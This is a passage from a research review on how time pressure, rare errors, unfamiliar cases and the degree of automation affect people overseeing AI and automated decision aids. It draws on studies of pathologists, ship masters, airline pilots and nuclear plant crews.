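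In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been right without help switched to the wrong side of the threshold after seeing wrong advice. Nineteen of these cases happened with the countdown and 19 without, so counting only wrong decisions would have shown no effect of time pressure. But the errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth compared with 19 without it. Across all the images, the experts also moved closer to the AI's estimate under time pressure, from an average of 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it).

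The difference in error size is uncertain because each group had only 19 cases. Some of the 38 reversals might also have happened without the AI, since the same expert may judge an image differently two weeks later. In 29 other cases, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the correct side of the threshold after seeing correct advice. Judged by the threshold, the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it made the estimates more accurate on average. In their 2026 analysis of the same data, Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced staff relied on the AI less.

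Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack. They had 4 or 15 seconds, with or without advice from an AI. The researchers expected the shorter limit to increase reliance on the AI, but only the type of scenario had a reported effect on decisions. Participants felt slightly less responsible with four seconds (71 compared with 73, on a scale from −100 to 100) and with the AI's help (69 compared with 75). The researchers measured how often people attacked, which is a crude guide to reliance because people could follow the AI more closely without attacking more often if it recommended attacking about as often as they would have attacked anyway.

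Time limits can also change whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In *The PERFORM Study*, residents in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. AI models' scores fell from 76.9% to 67.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. The gap between the residents and the models therefore grew from about 4 percentage points to 18, although they worked separately, so the study did not test oversight. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people alone. A deadline can therefore make a person's check less likely to improve the result, even if the same check would be valuable with more time.

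### The time budget and a queue of recommendations

A person can oversee a recommendation properly only if

time available ≥ time to notice + time to verify + time to act

The time to verify includes any wait for information, and the time to act includes the minutes a ship needs to turn. In the experiments above, participants were already looking at the screen and acted by pressing a key or clicking, so they used almost all the available time to judge what they saw.

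When recommendations arrive in a stream, they also wait in a queue. Suppose each check takes 40 seconds. An operator who does nothing else can verify 90 recommendations an hour. If 120 arrive, 30, or a quarter, go unchecked. If phone calls take ten minutes of the hour, the operator can verify only 75, and 45 go unchecked.

The operator might instead check every recommendation in order. After an hour, 30 recommendations are waiting, and a new one will wait 20 minutes before the operator looks at it. If the decisions take effect within ten minutes, the operator is by then working nonstop on checks that come too late.

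Another option is to spend 30 seconds on each check and get through all 120. Suppose the aid is 90% reliable, so 12 of the 120 recommendations are wrong, and an operator doing full checks rejects half of the wrong ones. Full checks on 90 recommendations chosen at random will catch 4.5 errors on average. Shorter checks on all 120 will catch more than that if the operator still rejects more than 37.5% of the wrong recommendations.

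The alien experiment suggests that checking every case quickly is better than checking only some of them slowly. When the advice was shown first, time pressure cut the time per alien from 76 seconds to 41, and the share of wrong or inferior advice that participants did not follow fell from 59% to 41%. If they had used the same total time to examine 54% of the cases at the slower pace and accepted the AI's answer for the rest, they would have avoided only about 32% of that advice. But everything they needed was on the screen, and checking half of a list of symptoms is still useful. Many checks at work are of little use unless they are finished, such as an officer's call to a weather service about a storm.

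### How long a ship's master needs

An overseer has to be present and understand the situation before checking anything. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. Until the call, the ship has been running without the master's involvement, much as an automated ship would.

The masters said they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. For the most stressful call they could remember, they reported taking 3.1 minutes when 8.1 were available. That left five minutes to verify anything doubtful, decide and manoeuvre the ship. Earlier studies put the time for taking over control at 20 seconds or more, but the person was already in the control room.

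Although there is a margin on average, some masters need more time than they have. Nine of the 47 masters said they needed five minutes in an emergency, during which a ship travelling at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. The longest times reported were as high as ten minutes, which exceeds the average time available in the most stressful calls. Masters with more experience did not report shorter times.

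Of the 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 said the junior officer's handover was effective, but only 18 said the bridge's alarms and automated messages were. A person called to help an automated ship may receive only alarms and messages. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that masters may misremember events. The survey also excludes masters who did not survive their most stressful call. Even so, if three minutes is roughly right, the time needed to arrive and understand the situation can be much longer than the few seconds that separate the "high pressure" and "low pressure" groups in most of the experiments.

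### From a countdown to a working day

The finding that people check less thoroughly when they have less time probably carries over to real work, at least in direction. Students, online workers and pathologists all showed some form of this. It is less certain that people also rely more on the aid, because the result depends on the aid's quality, the stage at which time runs out, and what the researchers measure. The sizes of the effects are a poor guide to real work, where pressure rarely comes from a time limit on each decision.

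Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists have a pile of specimens to get through. A countdown sets the same time limit for every case, while a pathologist with a pile can spend ten seconds on an easy image and two minutes on a worrying one. If pathologists can tell which cases need the extra time, a countdown will exaggerate the harm of time pressure. But they will still spend only ten seconds on a wrong recommendation that looks ordinary.

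Time pressure in experiments is hard to compare with time pressure at work, as passport control shows. Hua and colleagues note reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, whereas people in experiments without a time limit usually compare two faces in five or six seconds. The two-second condition therefore looks harsher than the job. However, the target covers the whole processing of a passenger, and the officer has to meet it repeatedly with a queue in view. The face-matching experiment took participants about 22 minutes on average, much less than a full shift.

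Fatigue and interruptions make real work harder than a short experiment. An opponent who chooses when to attack can also make it harder, particularly where armed forces have already shortened the time for approving targets. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, add that merely anticipating a deadline can cause stress, and that sustained pressure can lead to exhaustion. They also argue that experts often develop shortcuts that work well under uncertainty. Results from novices may therefore not apply to experts, even when both decide equally fast.

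Boussemart and colleagues created time pressure more like that found at work. Sixteen people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had five minutes to assign missiles to missions, either by hand or with an automated planner. In one scenario, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan. The odds of using the automated planner doubled, and performance did not fall significantly. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the planner when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Sudden pressure seems to have led some people to use the automation and kept others from using it. One participant, an experienced US Air Force officer who was used to planning flights with a computer, accepted the automated plan as good enough and changed his approach little.

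Operators can also sometimes give themselves more time. A ship three nautical miles from a fixed hazard will reach it in ten minutes at 18 knots, but in 20 minutes at nine knots. A doctor can ask a colleague to take the next patient. Neerincx and colleagues note that people then have to judge whether waiting will improve the decision or merely delay it. Experiments with a fixed countdown don't give participants that choice, so they cannot show how well people make it. Employers can also allow more time through staffing and the design of the work.

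AI decision aids may increase time pressure rather than relieve it. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* describes a widespread expectation that AI will make health care faster, which can leave staff too little time to oversee it. It also recounts a study of judges who were supposed to review each case file themselves and then compare their conclusion with the AI's. Under heavy time pressure, they often followed the AI's recommendation without a separate review. People behave similarly in the laboratory, but there the experimenter sets the time limit independently of the aid, whereas at work the aid may be why time is short. If an employer buys software that speeds up each case and then sends the operator 120 cases an hour instead of 90, an operator who could once check every recommendation no longer can.

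## Rare errors and unfamiliar situations

Laboratory aids are often wrong. The Recommender, RoboLeader and the AI in the alien task gave wrong or inferior advice between 25% and 40% of the time. An aid bought by a hospital or shipping company may be wrong far less often, and that difference alone can make a useful check harmful, as in the earlier example with aids that were right 70% and 90% of the time.

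With an aid that is almost always right, the harm can be larger. Suppose an operator accepts 90% of right advice (h) and rejects 60% of wrong advice (c). With an aid that is right 75% of the time (r), the share of right decisions, r × h + (1 − r) × c, is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 82.5%

and with an aid that is right 99% of the time, it is

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 89.7%

Human oversight raises the accuracy of the worse aid by 7.5 points but lowers that of the better aid by 9.3 points.

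| | Aid right 75% of the time | Aid right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 250 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations the operator rejects | 150 | 6 |
| Right recommendations the operator rejects | 75 | 99 |
| Right decisions with oversight | 825 | 897 |
| Right decisions if the operator accepts everything | 750 | 990 |

An operator who overrules the worse aid is right two times in three. An operator who overrules the better one is right about one time in 18. To break even with the better aid while still catching 60% of its errors, the operator would have to accept 99.4% of its good advice. Even someone who caught every error could afford to discard only about one good recommendation in a hundred. (These figures again count every error equally.)

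### Whether the operator's behaviour would stay the same

The second calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that people treat a nearly perfect aid the same way as one that fails every fourth time. Earlier research on diagnostic aids, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that people depend on an aid more as its reliability rises, but by less than the improvement warrants. The hit rate would then be above 90% with the better aid, though perhaps still too low for the check to be worthwhile. The correct rejection rate would probably fall, as it does when people check less under time pressure.

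We can learn little about an aid that is right 99% of the time, even from experiments on aids that researchers call highly reliable. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) uses that description for a simulated collision-avoidance aid for ships. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a fuller account of the experiment, reports that the aid, called Caskade, gave the right advice on 24 of the 32 occasions when the ship had to turn. That is 75%, or 80% if one includes eight occasions when it correctly advised staying on course.

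The participants were 56 psychology students. In each scenario, another ship approached, and after 16 seconds Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or making no change. The student had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a manoeuvre, and then received a score for safety, efficiency and compliance with the collision regulations. The students accepted 75% of the correct advice about turns and 57% of the wrong advice. In a separate experiment with 72 students, Caskade was wrong on only four of the 32 turns. Those students accepted 72% of the correct advice and 68% of the wrong advice.

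When the aid made half as many errors, the correct rejection rate was therefore lower (32% instead of 43%) and the hit rate was no higher. By the formula, students made the right choice on about 67% of turns in both experiments, although always following the better version's advice would have given 87.5%. These results are weak evidence that people check less well when errors are rarer, because the two experiments used different students. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same error rate as the better version, participants rejected 15% of the wrong advice, so the correct rejection rate had already differed by 17 points for reasons other than reliability. It is also unclear how dangerous the "wrong" advice was, since in the 2022 experiment the ships passed much closer together when students rejected it than when they followed it.

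Pharmer and colleagues showed half of their students a confidence rating for each of Caskade's recommendations. This made no detectable difference to how often students accepted the advice or how safely they steered. The ratings may have varied too little to have an effect, since they ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the actual error rate on turns ranged from 41% in the hardest scenarios to zero in the easiest.

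### First failures and long runs without error

People are also worse at finding things that are rarely there. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, answering "nothing there" is almost always right, so it makes sense to stop looking sooner. An operator checking a reliable aid is in much the same position, because the aid rarely makes mistakes.

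A steady record can have this effect even if it is far from perfect. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system while they did other tasks in a flight simulation. The participants detected far fewer failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Researchers call it a *first-failure effect* when people cope worse with an aid's first mistake than with later ones. Under the related lumberjack model, the more of the work a machine does, the worse people cope when it fails.

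More recent work with AI has found similar results. In the experiments in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), lay users became more likely to accept wrong recommendations after using the AI repeatedly. They used it only for simple tasks over the course of an experiment, which is far less exposure than a year of night watches.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get little feedback on a model's mistakes judge it by whether it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. This is reasonable, but it can mislead them in unfamiliar conditions. An officer who has seen routing software pick sensible routes in fair weather for months may come to trust it in a hurricane, although the fair-weather routes did not test how it handles one.

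An operator who accepts the first bad recommendation after years of good ones has also not necessarily reasoned badly. Zhang discusses a proposal by Fok and Weld to judge reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person on that decision, regardless of the outcome. By that standard, an officer who follows an aid with an excellent record may have done the right thing even if the ship ends up in trouble. Laboratory studies would usually score the same decision as automation bias. The two standards give different results most often when errors are rare, and which one seems fairer depends largely on whether the officer could have learned from anything available on the bridge that this case was different.

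### New to the aid, new to the operator, or new to both

An aid's average reliability is a poor guide to its performance in unusual cases. Suppose an aid is right 99.5% of the time in ordinary situations and 50% of the time in unfamiliar ones, which make up 1% of cases. Its overall reliability is still about 99%, but half of its errors come from the unfamiliar cases. An operator with the earlier rates (right 90% of the time when the aid is right and 60% when it is wrong), checking every case, would raise accuracy in unfamiliar cases from 50% to 75% but lower it in ordinary ones from 99.5% to about 90%. If the operator could tell which cases were unfamiliar and checked only those, total errors would fall by a quarter.

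Whether the operator can tell depends on who is meeting the situation for the first time.

- A situation may be new to the aid only. A master who has sailed the Caribbean for 30 years may recognise a storm that the software models badly. Here the person has most to contribute.
- It may be new to the operator only. A master making a first voyage through ice, with software built on decades of ice data, would usually do well to accept its advice.
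- It may be new to both, as when a storm behaves in a way that neither the software's designers nor the officers have met before.

An operator may not be able to tell whether a situation that is new to them is also new to the software. A ship's master, for example, knows that the ice is unfamiliar, but not whether the software's data cover it. Explanations may not help much, because the operator has to know something about the answer to judge them. In one experiment in Zhang's thesis, explanations showing which features had influenced the AI led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations on easy decisions but not on hard ones.

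### Thirty pilots and a bad detour

The most instructive study of a situation that was new to the aid but not to the operator is Layton, Smith and McCoy's *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994). Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, planned detours around bad weather. Each pilot worked through the same four cases with a program that displayed weather, winds, fuel and arrival times.

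The program came in three versions, with ten pilots randomly assigned to each. With the first, pilots had to sketch every route themselves, leg by leg. With the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The third had the same tools but also showed a suggested detour as soon as the case began.

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio with scattered thunderstorms along the way. The program looked for a route clear of forecast turbulence and rain, but did not allow for errors in the forecast. It proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and these two might well have merged, so an experienced pilot had good reason to reject the route. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose it, as did three of the ten who could ask the program for a route and four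 of the ten who saw its route at the start.

Layton and colleagues emphasise that 40%, but with groups of ten, chance alone would produce a gap as large as four against one about three times in ten. The pilots' actions and comments while planning are better evidence. Nine of the ten who saw the suggestion at the start worked out more than one kind of detour in detail, compared with five of those who sketched. Several of them produced a western route, dropped it after noticing moderate turbulence forecast for its last third, and then chose the eastern route without examining it as critically. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

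These pilots looked at the most alternatives of the three groups, and by that measure would have seemed the most diligent. Their checking went wrong because they already had the suggestion to return to when they found a flaw in the alternative.

The evidence from the first case is stronger. The program suggested a route that passed fairly close to a storm, on its north side. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions chose that route, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Six of the sketchers stayed further from the storm. To draw the next leg, they had to zoom in on the point where the route turned back towards the bad weather, and some of them then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Most of the other pilots looked at the whole route on a national map and thought it seemed fine. The suggestion did no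 harm in this case, because all the routes were acceptable, but it changed what the pilots thought about.

Making people do more of the work also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which added about eight minutes and used 3% more fuel. Three sketchers never looked at the winds. In the third case, one sketcher chose the poor eastern route unaided, and another went all the way round the storms, using 24% more fuel than the western route would have.

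Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reported results from 27 flight dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. They concluded that a suggestion shown early affects both how people assess the situation and how they compare the alternatives. They call an aid *brittle* if it fails in situations its design did not allow for, and note that designers sometimes deliberately oversimplify the model to save money or time. The usual safeguard is to keep an expert in charge, but their results suggest that the aid can make this safeguard less effective.

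The bad detour was also something of a first failure, since the pilots had already seen the program handle two cases well. But they had spent only about an hour and a half learning to use it. After five years of use, a pilot might trust such a program more, or might have learned that it ignores uncertainty in forecasts, which would be reason enough to reject the eastern route. The experiment can't show which would happen.

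### AI models on data unlike their training data

Machine-learning models create this problem in a form that researchers can control. A model learns from a set of examples, and researchers usually test it on other examples drawn at random from the same set. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that experiments on people working with AI have used the same method, and so have studied the AI under the best possible conditions, where people have little to add.

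The researchers trained simple models on part of a dataset, then tested people and models on both familiar cases, which resembled the training data, and unfamiliar ones, which came from the part left out. In two tasks about criminal defendants, the models were trained only on people aged at least 25 or 26 and were also tested on younger ones. In the third task, guessing someone's profession from a short biography, the training data left out the shortest biographies. Each task had 1,296 online participants, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

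| Share of correct answers | Familiar: people alone | Familiar: AI alone | Unfamiliar: people alone | Unfamiliar: AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the defendant break the terms of pretrial release? | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Will the defendant reoffend within two years? | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| What is the person's profession? | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was generally smaller, but people with the AI's help never did significantly better than the AI alone. Liu and colleagues had hoped for a better result because they expected people to be good at noticing when a case differed from those the model was trained on.

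The smaller shortfall doesn't show that people had become better overseers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that when the AI's accuracy drops, as it did by 13 points in the first task, the shortfall would shrink even if people did nothing differently. In the two tasks about defendants, people went along with fewer of the AI's wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases, which is some evidence of a real change, but they did not do so in the profession task. People's own accuracy on young defendants was also close to the 50% expected from guessing, so those cases were hard for people as well as the AI.

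In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin studied people's reliance on a model under *covariate shift*, a change in the mix of cases the model receives. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes such shifts as common in practice, which makes an AI's measured accuracy a doubtful guide to when people should rely on it.

People seem to have trouble changing how they treat an AI from one case to the next. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues had online participants adjust an AI's numerical predictions. Ideally, participants would have made small adjustments in usual cases and larger ones in unusual cases, where the AI was extrapolating. Those who saw a mixture made adjustments that were too similar across the two kinds. On average, they ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than participants who saw only one kind. Unusual cases were therefore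 easier to handle when participants saw nothing else, but an operator with a good aid will see them only occasionally.

Participants made better predictions when they were told whether a case was usual or unusual. According to *Warnings and Endorsements*, a warning on unusual cases reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35%, a message confirming that a case was usual reduced it by 28%, and the two together by 49%. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park et al. (2021) turned a measure of how unfamiliar a case was into a confidence score for medical AI. Participants relied on results with high scores and disregarded those with low ones.

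However, ignoring the AI on every unfamiliar case can be a mistake. In the profession task, the AI was right about 76.6% of the unfamiliar biographies, while people working alone were right about 68.4%. Participants who ignored the AI whenever they saw a warning would have lost about eight percentage points of accuracy on these biographies. Even when operators know that a case is unfamiliar to the AI, they still have to judge whether a person would do better.

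The warning also has to appear in the right cases. Software can easily flag a defendant younger than any in its training data. It is harder to flag a storm whose wind speed, pressure and position are all ordinary but which is about to turn in an unusual direction. Current AI models are trained on such vast and varied data that even their developers may struggle to say what counts as unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues used simple linear models and drew the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases themselves, so their experiments are now more useful as history than as a guide to how often current models fail or how obvious those failures are.

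### A failure met once in years

If an officer gets ten recommendations a day on 200 days a year, and the software makes one dangerous error in five years, the error rate is one in 10,000 recommendations. At that rate, a student who completed 200 missions with one recommendation each would have about a 2% chance of encountering even one error. It would take about half a million missions to produce the 50 errors that each participant encountered in the Recommender experiment.

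Researchers can raise the AI's error rate, which changes how people behave, or insert a single error after a long run of good advice. The second approach is closer to the officer's situation, but each participant supplies only one useful decision, because later errors would no longer be the first. Even with a hundred participants, the estimated share who correctly reject the bad advice would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction.

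A session of a few hours also can't reproduce changes that develop over years of using the aid. An officer who no longer plans routes by hand may lose the skill. A company whose software has never failed may stop paying for an independent forecast, or send ships out with fewer officers. By the time the software fails, some of the crew may never have worked without it. All of these changes would make the failure harder to catch.

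Volunteers have reason to expect errors. The Caskade students knew from their instructions that the aid was imperfect, and people who sign up for an experiment on decision aids may guess as much. They can therefore seem more alert to a planted failure than they would be at work. Professionals might also do worse in a simulation than on a real ship, if the simulation lacks the small signs that would have alerted them.

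Experimenters can also plant only the failures they think of, and the most important failures may be ones nobody anticipated. Layton and colleagues had predicted that pilots who received suggestions would think less about uncertainty in the forecasts, but they didn't foresee that this would happen in their first case. They remarked that they had made the same oversight as their pilots. Accident reports cover failures that nobody planned, but mostly the ones that ended badly. If a mate notices that the storm data are old and the captain turns in time, there is usually no inquiry, so the reports can't show how often people catch such errors.

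## Professional operators in realistic work

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers. If their behaviour is a good guide to oversight at work, professionals in realistic simulators should behave similarly. The most direct argument over whether they do concerns the degree of automation.

### The lumberjack model

According to the lumberjack model, the more of the work a machine does, the better people perform while it functions and the worse they perform when it fails. The name refers to the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of software that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. Surgeons should work faster and more accurately with a more automated version, but an error in that version should also do more damage. According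 to the model, this is because people who leave more to the machine lose situation awareness.

Automation can take over four stages of a task. In a hospital, for example, a system might point out abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and give the drug through a pump. The degree of automation rises when the system takes on later stages or does more within a stage. Software that recommends an action is at the third stage.

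Onnasch and colleagues tested the model in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the systems within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed, treating two systems as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

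Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and people do significantly better with the most automated one than with the other two, which tie. Of the three possible pairs of systems, two have the same order in both rankings, none has the opposite order, and one is tied on performance, so

τ = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82

Tau measures the direction of an effect but not its size, so the answer would be the same whether the best system saved people half a second or prevented half of their errors.

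| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation worked | 8 | 0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All of these averages fit the model, and all except the one for workload were statistically significant. But the measure of failure covers experiments in which the automation stopped working and people had to do the job themselves, which is not quite the kind of failure that matters most for oversight. An officer whose routing software goes blank knows that it has failed, unlike an officer whose software recommends a plausible but dangerous route. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor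 situation awareness and combined it with more direct tests of what people knew about the situation, so the last row does not measure automation bias separately.

The trade-off looked sharpest in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also helped choose an action. In these, τ was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. However, going by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. The same research group ran both, and two of its members co-wrote the meta-analysis. The −0.90 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for having software present its analysis and leave the choice to the operator, though that may still be good advice.

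Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. These four give the model little support:

- Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) had military personnel plan routes for unmanned aircraft in a commercial simulator. Routine performance was worse with more automation (τ = −0.82), and situation awareness did not differ.
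- Cummings and Mitchell (2007) tested active-duty military personnel on a futuristic task with several unmanned aircraft. The degree of automation affected neither routine performance nor situation awareness.
- Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found no effect on air traffic controllers in any of the categories in the meta-analysis.
- Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found that more automation improved the routine performance of airline pilots in a full simulator.

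The experiment by Calhoun and colleagues is the closest of the four to the routing tasks described earlier, and its result contradicts the part of the model that hardly anyone disputes. But its participants were new to the task, so it can't show the effect of expertise, and the pooled results from it don't cover failures.

In 2014, the pooled evidence on whether professionals perform worse after a breakdown when more of the task was automated came from one experiment, with air traffic controllers, which found no effect. The case for such an effect may be stronger than this suggests, because Onnasch and colleagues cite Sarter and Schroeder's pilots as an example of the trade-off, although their own table of results records only the routine benefit. The airline pilots who accepted a bad detour in the experiment by Layton and colleagues are another reason to doubt that professional experience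 removes the problem.

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the model with licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The experiment dates from 2002, as they explain in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018).

A computerised procedure system guided each crew through a test of the plant's pressure relief valves. The crews worked with four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual. During the test, which took about half an hour, they opened and closed 16 small pilot valves. One of these failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief valves into use again. Each time, the crew had to close off the stuck valve with a separate block valve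 before the plant lost too much coolant.

With more automation, crews were not significantly slower or worse at handling the failure, and their workload did not fall. Their measured situation awareness rose, contrary to the model's prediction.

Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed two related experiments. In the first, from 2002, mostly with engineers working alone, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures when nothing went wrong. The degree of automation had no significant effect on how they handled failures, but the reported statistics suggest there were only about six participants, too few to rule out a substantial harm. In the second, from 2009, software started up a simulated plant from cold and brought it to half power while the operators helped with failures. The researchers flagged 17 of 144 cases as ones where operators had probably lost track of what was happening.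 After process experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent. The study tested only a high degree of automation, so it can't show how the same operators would have done with less.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment with the licensed crews was not a proper test of the model. They raised five objections, some stronger than others.

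Their main objection is that a valve failed, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack model is about what happens when the automation itself disappears or makes a mistake, such as by recommending the wrong step. A working system that helps crews manage faults should help more when it does more. Jamieson and Skraaning have since explained that the automation could not proceed past the stuck valve because a condition for the next step was not met, so the crews did lose some of its support. But nobody tested whether they would follow a wrong instruction, so the objection holds for human oversight.

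Wickens and colleagues also object that the experiment did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged. It therefore can't show whether more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at handling failures. The objection is correct but less damaging, because the prediction about failures can be tested on its own.

The objection to the measure of situation awareness is sound. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that the position of a valve is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The usual alternative is to pause the simulation and question the operators, which interrupts the work being studied. Jamieson and Skraaning also complain of a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis accepted very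 indirect measures of situation awareness, including mistakes. That criticism is fair, but the rise among the nuclear crews is still poor evidence that automation improved their awareness. The average of −0.29 in the meta-analysis is not much better evidence that automation generally reduces it.

There were only eight crews in each condition, so Wickens and colleagues suspect that the experiment could have missed a real effect. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded with a larger dataset that included two more scenarios from the same series. They again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and put the analysis's statistical power at 94%. This addresses much of the objection, but a power figure refers to an effect of a particular size, and a smaller effect could still matter in a nuclear plant.

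Finally, the operators' own ratings fitted the model. With more automation, they reported more difficulty staying involved and poorer cooperation with the system, and Jamieson and Skraaning found both effects statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the question most directly. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the operators may simply have disliked the new automation or been unused to it. The ratings can't establish that performance suffered when the measurements found no change, but they could be an early sign of trouble, since crews may notice they are struggling to follow the automation before it slows them in tasks such as closing a valve.

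Endsley (2024), who helped develop the concept of situation awareness, has also defended the lumberjack model. One of her objections was that the crews did not have to do several tasks at once. This looks wrong, since the crews were diagnosing one disturbance while watching for others and following procedures.

The experiment with licensed crews therefore shows that a designer can't apply the model's prediction about automation that fails to every failure in an automated plant, but it doesn't refute the prediction. Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the model applies to complex real work.

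Jamieson and Skraaning's more basic objection is that the degree of automation may be impossible to measure in a real plant. In a 1998 experiment, process experts sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. When the researchers later tried to confirm this by measuring how many actions the automatic devices took, how long they were active and how often operators stepped in, they could produce almost any order by changing the formula. Jamieson and Skraaning give a similar example from aviation, where several airlines wrote policies that defined fixed levels of automation, then dropped them because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations.

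This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to place a whole plant or cockpit on one scale, but less so for a single decision aid. A program that displays storm data and recommends a route obviously does more of the work than one that only displays the data. The 2014 meta-analysis identified that step from information to recommendation as the most hazardous.

### What counts as a failure

The disagreement about the valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to write *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly makes it hard to say what a model of human performance explains. They use three aviation incidents to show what a narrow definition leaves out, and they sort failures by how they arise.

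In an *elementary* failure, one function of the automation stops working or gives bad output, perhaps because of a programming error or a loss of power. In a *systemic* failure, the automation may work as designed but receive bad data or operate in conditions its designers did not allow for. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for example, automatic controls acted on false sensor readings. In a *breakdown in interaction*, the design keeps people from understanding what the automation is doing, for example when the automation changes mode without making this obvious. Skraaning and Jamieson list poor training, heavy workload and similar organisational causes separately.

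The weather program on the ship El Faro delivered the files it was meant to deliver, but the storm data in them were hours old. By a narrow definition, the program had not failed. A test of whether officers notice when such a program crashes would reveal little about whether they notice that its data are old.

The journal published 15 commentaries on the paper. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), van Paassen, Landman and colleagues argue that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them, so they see any loss of support as a failure of the automation. This favours Jamieson and Skraaning in the argument about the valve. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw thinks specialists in human performance should concentrate on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, including when the automation works as designed but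 still leads to an accident.

Other commentators wanted a wider view. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, proposes studying failures across whole groups of people and machines, which would include the mate on El Faro who proposed a turn and the captain who refused it. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses the limits of the concept as the boundaries of the system expand. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that if every bad outcome counts as an automation failure, the term no longer helps in designing experiments. They are right that experimenters have to choose something specific to test, but that choice limits how the results can be used.

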